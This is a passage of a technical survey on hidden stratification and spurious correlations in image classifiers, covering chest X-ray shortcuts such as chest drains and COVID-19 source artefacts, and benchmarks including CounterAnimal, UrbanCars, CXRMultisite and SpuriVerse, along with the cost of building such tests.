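A chest drain is a tube that lets air out of the chest after a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It is excellent evidence of a pneumothorax, but it appears only after someone has diagnosed one. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained on the NIH images had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

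In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated. A warning from the network would be useful for the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time on images with a drain and 60% of the time on images without one. This comparison exaggerates the difference in skill, because a pneumothorax is more common in images with a drain. The AUC figures are better evidence. If both subgroups had the same comparison images, though, the overall AUC would be about 0.91 rather than the reported 0.87, so the comparison images may have differed.

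Testing at another hospital might not reveal this failure. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a network could learn to detect chest tubes. They also warned that cues from common medical practice may work at every hospital and still make a network useless in an emergency department.

#### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

The NIH labels record pneumothorax but not drains. A benchmark builder who knows the groups can simply count the errors in each, but here someone had to discover the groups first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

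- In schema completion, an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels the test images. On hip fractures, a network detected 98.1% overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. The method can't find a subgroup that the expert leaves off the list.
- In error auditing, an expert looks through the network's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Rare subgroups are easy to miss this way.
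- In algorithmic measurement, software groups the test images by the network's internal features and compares the error rates. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

The clustering worked much worse on X-rays of bones and joints. The network's AUC was 0.98 on images with metal hardware and 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease, but the high-error and low-error clusters contained nearly the same share of each. Clustering can therefore suggest subgroups to check, but it is weak evidence that no subgroup exists when it fails to find one.

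### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had usually taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach by combining 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. They also built a second dataset with both sources in the Valencia region of Spain.

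When the images for each label come from a different source, every systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly, so group DRO has no minority group to emphasise. The same is true of the later MetaShift test with shelves. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek said that methods for reducing weaker associations do not work when the association is perfect.

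Networks trained on the two datasets had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their own sources. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. They had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer because its sources were more alike, but the network trained on it also did much worse on the other dataset.

The gap might exist only because published figures show unusually clear cases of the disease. To test this, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did with simpler networks.

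#### Several cues at once

Heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, arrows, image edges and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then altered some of these cues. When they swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%, while the positive image's fell only from above 99.9% to about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. This is good evidence that the network used the markers, but the published figures come from individual images and do not measure how much each cue contributes overall.

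Blocking one cue may leave others in place. *Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2021) reports that blacking out everything outside the lungs did not change a network's performance or remove the bias. This fits the finding that most regions of an NIH image are enough to identify the hospital.

Some cues also work at new hospitals. Networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in both datasets, and either could correlate with COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they inferred the share rather than measuring it directly. They also found that networks can learn real signs of the disease. An image generator trained to make negative X-rays look positive made the lungs more opaque.

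*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested existing datasets with classifiers that each respond to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. Both cues separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The result supports careful curation, but a dataset can pass these tests and still contain a cue that nobody has trained a detector for.

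### Medical studies from 2025 and 2026

The three early studies used old networks, so their scores do not describe current systems. But their explanation depends mainly on how people collected the data, and researchers still report similar problems. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes software that checks X-ray collections before training. The paper names shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically usable COVID-19 models, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

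The most detailed recent evidence comes from mammograms. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) tested networks on small regions of breast images while accounting for overlap between subgroups. Breast density, race and age are related, so when a benchmark divides images by one attribute at a time, a gap that seems to follow one of them may come from another. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers adjusted for those three factors. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but density did affect false alarms.

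In cancer pathology, the review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026) still lists hidden subgroups among recurring failures and recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup. The mammography and pathology papers suggest that the problem persists in medical imaging, but they can't show how common it is in current chest X-ray systems.

### Turning the findings into benchmarks

Researchers turn such a finding into a benchmark by choosing one known cue and setting its strength themselves. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) imitates the pneumonia study with images from NIH and a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou. NIH supplies 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases in the two training sets, but only 10% in the test set. The hospital cue probably includes differences in patients' ages as well as in scanners.

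Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, combined X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, collected at a Boston hospital, and CheXpert, collected at Stanford. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy images from CheXpert. The test set reversed these proportions. A classifier trained with ERM correctly labelled 89% of new images mixed in the training proportions, but only 37% of the reversed test set. These figures imply that it was right on about 95% of the images that fitted the main training pattern (pneumonia from MIMIC-CXR, healthy from CheXpert) and about 30% of the rest.

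Their own method uses the outer border of each image, which contains no lung, to estimate what can be inferred about the label from the source. It then reweights the training images so that the border no longer predicts pneumonia, and learns features that carry no information about the border. This raised accuracy on the reversed test to 61%, a large gain over ERM, but always giving the same answer would score 50%.

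#### CXRMultisite

Yang and colleagues used this design to build CXRMultisite, a much larger dataset in which the hospital is the spurious attribute. They call it semi-synthetic because the X-rays are real but they created the correlation by choosing which ones to keep. The smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 training images, and ERM's worst-group accuracy is 50.1%.

Their description does not match their group sizes. They write that 90% of the healthy patients come from CheXpert, but the largest training group has 299,089 images and their CheXpert dataset has only 222,792 in total. They probably swapped the two hospitals in the description. This does not affect the logic of the test, which requires only that one hospital has most of the pneumonia cases and the other has most of the healthy patients.

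If the 90% figures are otherwise right, the odds of pneumonia differ between the hospitals by a factor of 81, about twice the factor of 43 between Mount Sinai and NIH. The correlation is therefore strong but not wildly unrealistic. Only about 1.7% of the training images would show pneumonia. This severe class imbalance means the low score can't be due to the hospital cue alone.

The score warrants caution. The test set is a random tenth of the images, so the smallest group should have about 68 test images, which gives a standard error of six percentage points for one run. Seven other training methods also score within 0.1 points of ERM, at about chance level. They may all be failing in the same way, in which case the score is weak evidence of how much ERM in particular relies on the hospital.

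#### CheXpert

Yang and colleagues also use CheXpert by itself, without creating a correlation. The network predicts whether an X-ray has the label "No Finding". Combining the two label values with gender and three categories of race gives twelve groups, the smallest of which has 506 of the 167,093 training images. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 41.7%, compared with 68.6% for the same task on MIMIC-CXR, where the smallest group has 7,846 images.

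The comparison fits the idea that rarity hurts accuracy, but the two collections also differ in their patients and class frequencies. Yang and colleagues classify the shift in CheXpert as attribute and class imbalance, not spurious correlation, so the low score is not evidence that the network uses race or gender as a cue. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy also lowered worst-group accuracy on CheXpert by an average of 30.9 points, a larger drop than on CelebA.

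Demographic groups are convenient because hospital records already contain the attributes that define them. But each group can include both treated and untreated patients, so a network could score equally well on all twelve and still miss collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain.

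## CounterAnimal and UrbanCars: tests for models trained on web images

The networks that failed on Waterbirds, CelebA and chest X-rays were trained on those skewed datasets. Many developers now instead use a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Such a model may still fail, because web photographs contain their own correlations, such as the one between polar bears and snow.

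### Zero-shot classification

An image-text model has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which both produce vectors of the same length. Training adjusts them so that the vector of each image is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The best-known such model is CLIP, from OpenAI, and researchers also use the name for other models trained in the same way. To classify a photograph $x$, a developer writes a short text $t_c$ for each label $c$, such as "a photo of a camel", and chooses the label whose text vector is most similar to the image vector:

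$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the encoders, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

An early test used Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water. Recent ERM baselines trained on the skewed images have about the same worst-group accuracy as CLIP's 70.1%, so the failure occurred even without training on that set.

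### CounterAnimal

Researchers had often found CLIP more robust than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that most of the tests behind this finding were designed around the failures of ImageNet-trained networks. They built CounterAnimal to look for CLIP's own failures, using ordinary photographs. They worked in four steps:

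1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed by hand any photographs with the wrong animal, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal, or an animal that was mostly hidden or too small.
3. They gave each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, such as "water", "snow", "sky" or "human" (for example, an insect on a hand), and left out those that were hard to label.
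4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. If its accuracy on an animal differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the animal. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

CounterAnimal covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used to sort the photographs recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

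#### CLIP and ImageNet-trained networks

Wang and colleagues then tested many other models. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 45 animals. A ViT is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into square patches. B and L stand for "base" and "large", and the number is the width of a patch in pixels, so a lower number means finer detail.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
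|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (did the sorting) | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

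Every CLIP model did worse on the hard group. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) plots results for the original set of CLIP models and also finds a gap of more than five points for each. The ImageNet-trained networks had smaller drops than CLIP models of the same design. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 were almost equally accurate on the easy photographs, but ViT-L/14 was about five points behind on the hard ones.

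#### The choice of backgrounds

Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model's errors to choose the best and worst backgrounds. This guarantees a large drop for that model, even if some of the difference is due to chance, so the drop of 30.2 points is not a fair estimate of how much the model relies on backgrounds. The drop shrank to 23.5 points when they replaced the single text for each animal with an average over 80 phrasings.

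They tested the objection by repeating the sorting with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table compares the drops on the two versions, in percentage points.

| Network | Sorted by CLIP | Sorted by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 24 | 20 |
| ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 | 15 | 23 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 17 | 17 |
| ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 | 10 | 18 |

The ranking reverses, although the difference for the ViT-B/16 pair is tiny in the second version. CounterAnimal therefore shows that the two kinds of network have trouble with different backgrounds, not that ImageNet-trained networks are more robust than CLIP in general. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the networks learn different things. The second version is also the best evidence that CLIP's failure is real, because the CLIP models they tested lost between 9 and 21 points even though no CLIP model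 was used in the sorting.

Another problem is that these are real photographs, so more than the background changes between groups. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying with its wings open, while one in water is standing. Some of the drop may come from the unusual pose. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a benchmark that avoids this by generating several backgrounds for each image in 33 classes, but the resulting pictures are artificial.

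Wang and colleagues also checked whether the easy backgrounds are more common on the web. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of web images, for each animal and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. For polar bears, they counted 17 images with snow and one with grass. But for Arctic foxes, grass, the hard background, was slightly more common than snow (26 images against 23). The counts are small for many animals, but they support the explanation that CLIP does worse on backgrounds that are rare in its training data.

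#### Captions do not remove the correlation

One might hope that captions would help, since they can describe the animal and the background separately. Wang and colleagues prove that this need not happen, using a simplified model with linear encoders, one core feature and one background feature. Training makes the encoders reproduce how image features and caption features vary together. Suppose the background agrees with the label with probability $p$, and the two features have average sizes $\mu_{\text{core}}$ and $\mu_{\text{bg}}$. With two equally common labels, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the average product of the features is

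$$\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{core}}\, z_{\text{bg}}] = \mu_{\text{core}}\,\mu_{\text{bg}}\,(2p-1)$$

This is zero only if $p$ is one half. Otherwise, the encoders link the background to the animal's name. If the correlation is nearly perfect and the background feature is strong enough, the zero-shot classifier makes many errors on images whose background contradicts the label. The proof shows that this training method does not automatically protect against spurious correlations, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a real model.

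Their experiment with coloured backgrounds used nine kinds of object, each tied to its own colour in 80% of the training images. In the shifted test, objects appeared on colours that belonged to other classes. Before any further training, OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder scored 69.7% on ordinary test images and 68.3% on shifted ones. After training on the skewed images with captions, it scored 95.7% and 0.8%. Ordinary supervised training of the same encoder gave 94.4% and 5.3%. The zero-shot model was robust to these colours because its earlier training had not linked them to the objects, and it lost that robustness once it was trained on data that did.

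#### Evidence in CLIP's favour

*From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. It measured how well each model separated true images of a class from misleading ones, such as images with an object that often accompanies the class. Larger CLIP models did better. However, CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with text inside the image. Some of the misleading images came from a list of 50 known artefacts of one dataset, and CounterAnimal suggests such a list may favour models trained on other data.

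### UrbanCars

Waterbirds and CounterAnimal each vary one cue, the background. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study two cues at once. Each picture shows a car in the middle of a scene, with a smaller object to its right. The classifier must label the car "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a pickup truck or van. The scene and the smaller object are both spurious attributes.

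UrbanCars was built in a similar way to Waterbirds. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the team used a segmentation program to cut cars out of a collection of images covering 196 car models. They pasted the cars onto city scenes, such as alleys and crosswalks, or onto forest, field and desert roads, then added an urban object (a fire hydrant, sign, parking meter or traffic light) or a country one (a cow, horse or sheep). The division of car models into urban and country types is odd in at least one case, since the Aston Martin V8 Vantage is an urban car as a coupé and a country car as a convertible.

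Each cue matches the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. There are 4,000 training images per label, which gives these groups for each type of car:

| Background | Second object | Share | Images per label | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 | about 99% |
| Misleads | Matches | 4.75% | 190 | 82.3% |
| Matches | Misleads | 4.75% | 190 | 86.4% |
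| Misleads | Misleads | 0.25% | 10 | 28.4% |

The accuracies are for a ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues trained with ERM. Its accuracy falls by 13 to 17 points when one cue misleads, but by about 71 when both do, far more than the two separate drops combined. This is because a cue that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of its label by 19. If one cue misleads and the other doesn't, the two factors cancel, and the prediction depends on the car. If both mislead, the cues alone put the odds against the right answer at 361 to 1. A benchmark that varies only one cue can therefore make a network look more robust than it is, because other cues in the image may compensate for the misleading one.

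#### Suppressing one cue

Li and colleagues next tried methods for reducing reliance on spurious cues. A developer who uses group DRO may have labels for only one of the two cues. The table shows group DRO's accuracy with different sets of group labels.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
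| Group DRO, background labels only | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |

With background labels only, the network handled misleading backgrounds better and misleading objects much worse. Object labels had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one cue increases reliance on the other, and they compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole brings up another.

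But their measure exaggerates the effect. They assess reliance on the object with pictures whose background matches the label, which helps an ERM network classify them. Once training has suppressed the network's use of the background, accuracy on these pictures would fall even if the network relied on the object as much as before. This also explains why accuracy rose when both cues were misleading.

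We can correct for this by averaging over matching and misleading backgrounds. A misleading object then lowers accuracy by about 33 points with ERM and about 40 with group DRO and background labels. A misleading background lowers it by 37 points with ERM and 44 with group DRO and object labels. So group DRO did increase reliance on the cue it had no labels for, but by about a fifth, while the published gaps more than double.

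The effects of other methods varied widely. Discarding images until the groups defined by the object were equal in size increased the average drop in accuracy from a misleading background from 37 to 64 points. Domain-independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue, barely changed the drop (38 points). Suppressing one cue can therefore greatly increase reliance on another, but it doesn't always.

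#### Methods without labels for the cues

Methods that infer the groups from a network's early errors have a related problem. After one pass through the data, the ERM network's answers matched the background label in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object label in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Liu and colleagues' method repeats the images that a first network misclassifies, so its results depend on when that network stops training. With errors from the first pass, the method reduced the accuracy drop for misleading backgrounds from 15.3 to 8.1 points but raised the drop for misleading objects from 11.2 to 13.3. With errors from the second pass, the drop was 23.3 points for misleading backgrounds and 5.3 for misleading objects.

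Li and colleagues' own method trains a classifier on images with the background or the object swapped, using a separate final layer for each kind of swap. It kept all the drops below six points. A developer using it must know what both cues are, but does not need to label them in each image.

The failure is still easy to reproduce. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained with ERM averaged 98.5% accuracy on images mixed in the same proportions as the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was only 20.0%. Several methods that used no labels for the cues scored between 23% and 32%. The paper's own method reached 94.1% when it started from a list of cues supplied by a person.

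### Web-trained models with several cues

All the UrbanCars networks described above were trained on the skewed pictures. Li and colleagues tested web-trained models on a different cue, which they discovered in ImageNet. Many training photographs in its "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle. When they added a similar watermark to all the test photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points. Zero-shot CLIP models lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points overall, but their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points, which suggests that they also treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so this rise is only six to eight images. The explanation is plausible, though, because Li and colleagues also found cartons with such watermarks in LAION.

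#### 194 models on CelebA and UrbanCars

The largest test of web-trained models so far is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), which evaluated 194 public image-text models without further training. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion images. The tasks were ImageNet, hair colour on CelebA and car type on UrbanCars.

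One of the best models, a version of Google's SigLIP family of image-text models, had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Its CelebA accuracy is about the same as group DRO's and about twice ERM's. A network that never trains on a skewed dataset can therefore avoid most of the failure. But good average accuracy did not guarantee this. Another model had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (83.0% against 83.1%) but scored 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group.

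The table gives the Spearman correlation of each score with the size of the model and of its training set. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size, using 26 pairs in 11 sets. On average, the larger model was 2.6 points better on ImageNet but 0.6 points worse on the worst CelebA group and 4.2 points worse on the worst UrbanCars group.

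These comparisons are good evidence that larger models don't reliably do better on UrbanCars, but weak evidence that they do worse. The larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13. The differences ranged from a gain of 35 points to a loss of 48, so the average loss of 4.2 points is within one standard error of zero. All five sets of SigLIP and SigLIP2 models got worse from the smallest model to the largest, while only one of the other six sets did.

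Some of this variation may have little to do with spurious cues. In a zero-shot task with two labels, the wording of the prompts may make a model favour one label, and it will then do badly on every group with the other label, whatever the background. Sarridis and colleagues described country cars as "truck", "jeep" and "pickup", with no prompt for the vans and minivans also in that class. When they used 80 other phrasings, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak but, with 194 models, unlikely to be due to chance.

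#### More data or better data

Sarridis and colleagues found that training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did. Wang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on CounterAnimal. Among models trained on the same LAION data, the accuracy drop shrank from 20.0 points for a ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model. Increasing the data from 400 million to 2 billion images reduced the drop for a ViT-B/16 by only 0.9 points.

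Wang and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between two groups, while Sarridis and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group, which also rises when a model gets better at the task in general. The later study also included models that had learned very little. Those trained on 13 million unfiltered images averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. Including such models strengthens the correlation between data size and worst-group accuracy, but it doesn't show that more data would help a good model.

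Both teams recommend carefully filtered data. On CounterAnimal, filtered data gave smaller drops for the same network design. A ViT-L/14, for example, dropped 9.4 points when trained on DataComp and 16.0 when trained on LAION-2B. The UrbanCars evidence is less clear. Models trained on the filtered set DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst group, and models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this roughly 25-point gap to filtering alone, but the averages cover different network designs. Other comparisons in the same table show almost no benefit, with 62.8% for the filtered DFN-2B and 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

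### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model combines an image encoder with a language model so it can answer questions about a picture. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal, with 20 easily confused animals as possible answers. MiniGPT-4 fell from 48.0% on the easy photographs to 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5 fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops are smaller in percentage points than those of many CLIP models, but the two models started from lower accuracy. As a share of accuracy on the easy photographs, the drops were 17% and 25%, compared with about 17% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 in the same test.

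*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), by Yang, Lee and colleagues, introduces a newer benchmark that covers a much wider range of cues. The team started from questions about real images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly. People and a language model picked out errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, and the team used artificial images to check whether the cue was responsible. This produced 124 types of spurious correlation. Nobody has to guess the cues in advance with this approach, but it shares CounterAnimal's weakness, because the questions come from a particular model's errors.

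The team tested 15 open and closed models. Yang and Lee report on the project page that even the best systems of the time did poorly. They also report that training on artificial examples of varied cues raised accuracy from 37.1% to 78.4%, which suggests that a model can learn to resist spurious cues more generally. GPT-4o and the other models tested are now old, so we cannot tell from these scores how often current frontier models make such errors.

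The examples in a prompt can also introduce spurious correlations. Users often give a multimodal model a few labelled examples along with the question, and the model adapts to them without any change to its parameters. *On the Out Of Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that such examples can greatly improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, but that the method is vulnerable when a spurious correlation in the examples doesn't hold in the test images. For example, if a user supplies three photographs of cows on grass and three of camels on sand, the model may use the background to tell the animals apart.

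## The labour of building shifted tests, and cheaper ways to build them

The tests described so far all rest on work that people did by hand, either for the test itself or for an older collection that it reuses. To build one, someone has to:

1. name the cue, as Sagawa and colleagues did when they picked the background for Waterbirds;
2. label the cue in every image, unless the builder put it there, as with pasted backgrounds;
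3. find or compose enough images of the rare combinations, such as blond men;
4. set the share of each group in the training and test data;
5. check for wrong labels, and for differences between the groups that nobody intended.

Setting the proportions takes a few lines of code once the labels exist. Collecting, labelling and checking the images takes far longer because that work grows with their number.

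### Labelling and collecting photographs

MetaShift needed little new labelling because the photographs in Visual Genome already had tags. More than 33,000 crowd workers produced those tags over six months, after 15 months of experiments with the format, according to *Visual Genome* (2016), the paper that introduced the collection. They earned $6 to $8 an hour. For each of 108,249 photographs, they wrote an average of 42 short descriptions of regions in the picture, then picked out the objects in each description, about 21 per photograph.

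Checking the descriptions added more than 13 million votes to the work, because three workers voted on each of about 4.5 million. A description stayed in the collection only if at least two of the three workers judged it correct. The objects, which supply most of MetaShift's contexts, went through a check that was about ten times as fast. An object that no worker mentioned has no tag, which helps explain why MetaShift's tags are incomplete.

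Workers also used different words for the same thing, such as "man" and "person". Software matched each word to its most common meaning in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. It therefore matched "table" to a table of data instead of the piece of furniture. The team wrote rules by hand for the 30 most frequent errors of this kind and then asked workers to verify the matches.

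NICO and NICO++ start from web searches instead of existing tags. In the original NICO, the contexts differ from class to class, so a researcher cannot hold out one context for all classes at once. For *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) chose 80 classes and ten contexts that apply to all of them, such as grass and water. They added ten further contexts for each class, which could be a colour, an action or a camera angle. They used more than 32,000 search phrases, such as "dog sitting on grass", or about 20 for each of the 1,600 pairs of class and context.

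The searches returned over a million images. Two annotators examined each one, and it was kept only if both accepted it. About 232,400 images remained, fewer than one in four. This took at least two million judgements. At an assumed three seconds each, they would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, not counting the time spent choosing classes and phrases.

Some of the sets are still small. Most of the class-specific contexts have at least 50 images, but an accuracy measured on 50 images can have a standard error of seven percentage points. Requiring both annotators to agree may also have removed ambiguous photographs that a deployed classifier would have to handle.

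### Group labels for tuning

Developers also need group labels on validation images to choose the settings that give a method its best worst-group accuracy, because they can't measure that accuracy without them. This applies even to methods that train without group labels, such as the one by Liu and colleagues. Selecting settings by accuracy on the worst class avoids the need for group labels, and the next section examines how well it works.

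Rarer groups require more labelling, because a developer has to label about $n/r$ random images to find $n$ from a group that makes up a share $r$ of the data. Measuring an accuracy of 75% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 75 images from the group. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training images, so finding 75 of them means labelling about 8,300 photographs.

In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on small datasets meant to resemble medical projects with little data. For four of the five datasets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group made up 1% of the total, or eight training images and two validation images.

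Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For the methods that used group labels, Delzer and Bender chose settings by the average of the four group accuracies, so a single minority image moved the score by 12.5 points. A network with 40% accuracy on a minority group has a 16% chance of getting both validation images right, and one with 70% accuracy has only a 49% chance. A search over dozens of settings is therefore likely to include some poor ones that get both images right.

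The results were erratic. One task was to recognise smiling faces in photographs with a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling faces. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with labels inferred by software. Yet the software had inferred the right cue label for only 20% and 58% of the images it assigned to the two minority groups. The test set had 19,400 images, so the 36-point difference in accuracy is too large to be measurement error. Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups were the most likely cause of such reversals. Chance differences in training could also have contributed, and repeating the experiment with more validation images would distinguish the two causes.

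Another method removes the direction associated with the cue from one layer of the network. In one of the two hair-colour tests, it generalised best when Delzer and Bender applied it at the sixth layer, but it scored best on the validation images when they applied it at the first. Their study is strong evidence that two validation images per group are too few to choose settings reliably. Selection may be more reliable on the full CelebA dataset, which has 182 blond men for validation.

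#### Labels from software

Delzer and Bender consider hand labelling infeasible for large datasets, so they also tried to infer the groups. They used SpRAy, software that clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network, to group images classified for similar reasons. It recovered nearly all the labels when the cue was the brightness of a plain background, but gave no usable labels for gender in CelebA.

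The procedure still took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers inspected many plots and drew the clusters by hand. They also knew which cue to look for, and doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters.

The method that most often came first in their comparison needs no group labels. It alters each image until the network changes its answer, and an expert then decides whether the correct label has changed too. With four altered pictures for each of 1,000 images, the expert would have to judge 4,000 pictures, four times as many as when labelling the cue directly, but nobody would have to name the cue in advance. The experiment used a network trained on balanced data in place of the expert, so it did not measure how long a person would take or how often they would be wrong.

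### Cues that nobody listed

A hand-built test measures only the changes its builders thought of, however much they spend on images and careful labels. Delzer and Bender found two cues they had not been looking for. When SpRAy failed to sort CelebA by gender, it often grouped the photographs by background colour, which suggests that background colour was also correlated with hair colour in their sample. In microscope images of breast cancer tissue, it picked out pictures with a black bar that by chance appeared in only one class. The researchers had no group labels for either cue, so they could not measure how much it affected accuracy.

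With a larger budget, researchers can also pay people to look for more cues, for example by auditing a network's errors as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did. But a search that finds nothing more does not prove that the list is complete. Each added yes-or-no cue also doubles the number of groups. With two labels, one cue makes four groups and ten cues make 2,048, many of which would have few images or none.

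### BREEDS: reusing ImageNet's classes

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built a test without specifying any cue. They merged ImageNet's classes into broader superclasses, trained networks on some of the classes in each, and tested them on the others. For example, a network learns "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and then has to recognise Great Pyrenees and papillons. ImageNet's existing class labels serve as the group labels.

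The effort grows with the number of classes, not the number of images. A person can arrange the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes without working on the photographs. Training and test images also come from the same collection, so a drop in accuracy is less likely to reflect a different camera or way of gathering pictures.

#### Correcting the hierarchy by hand

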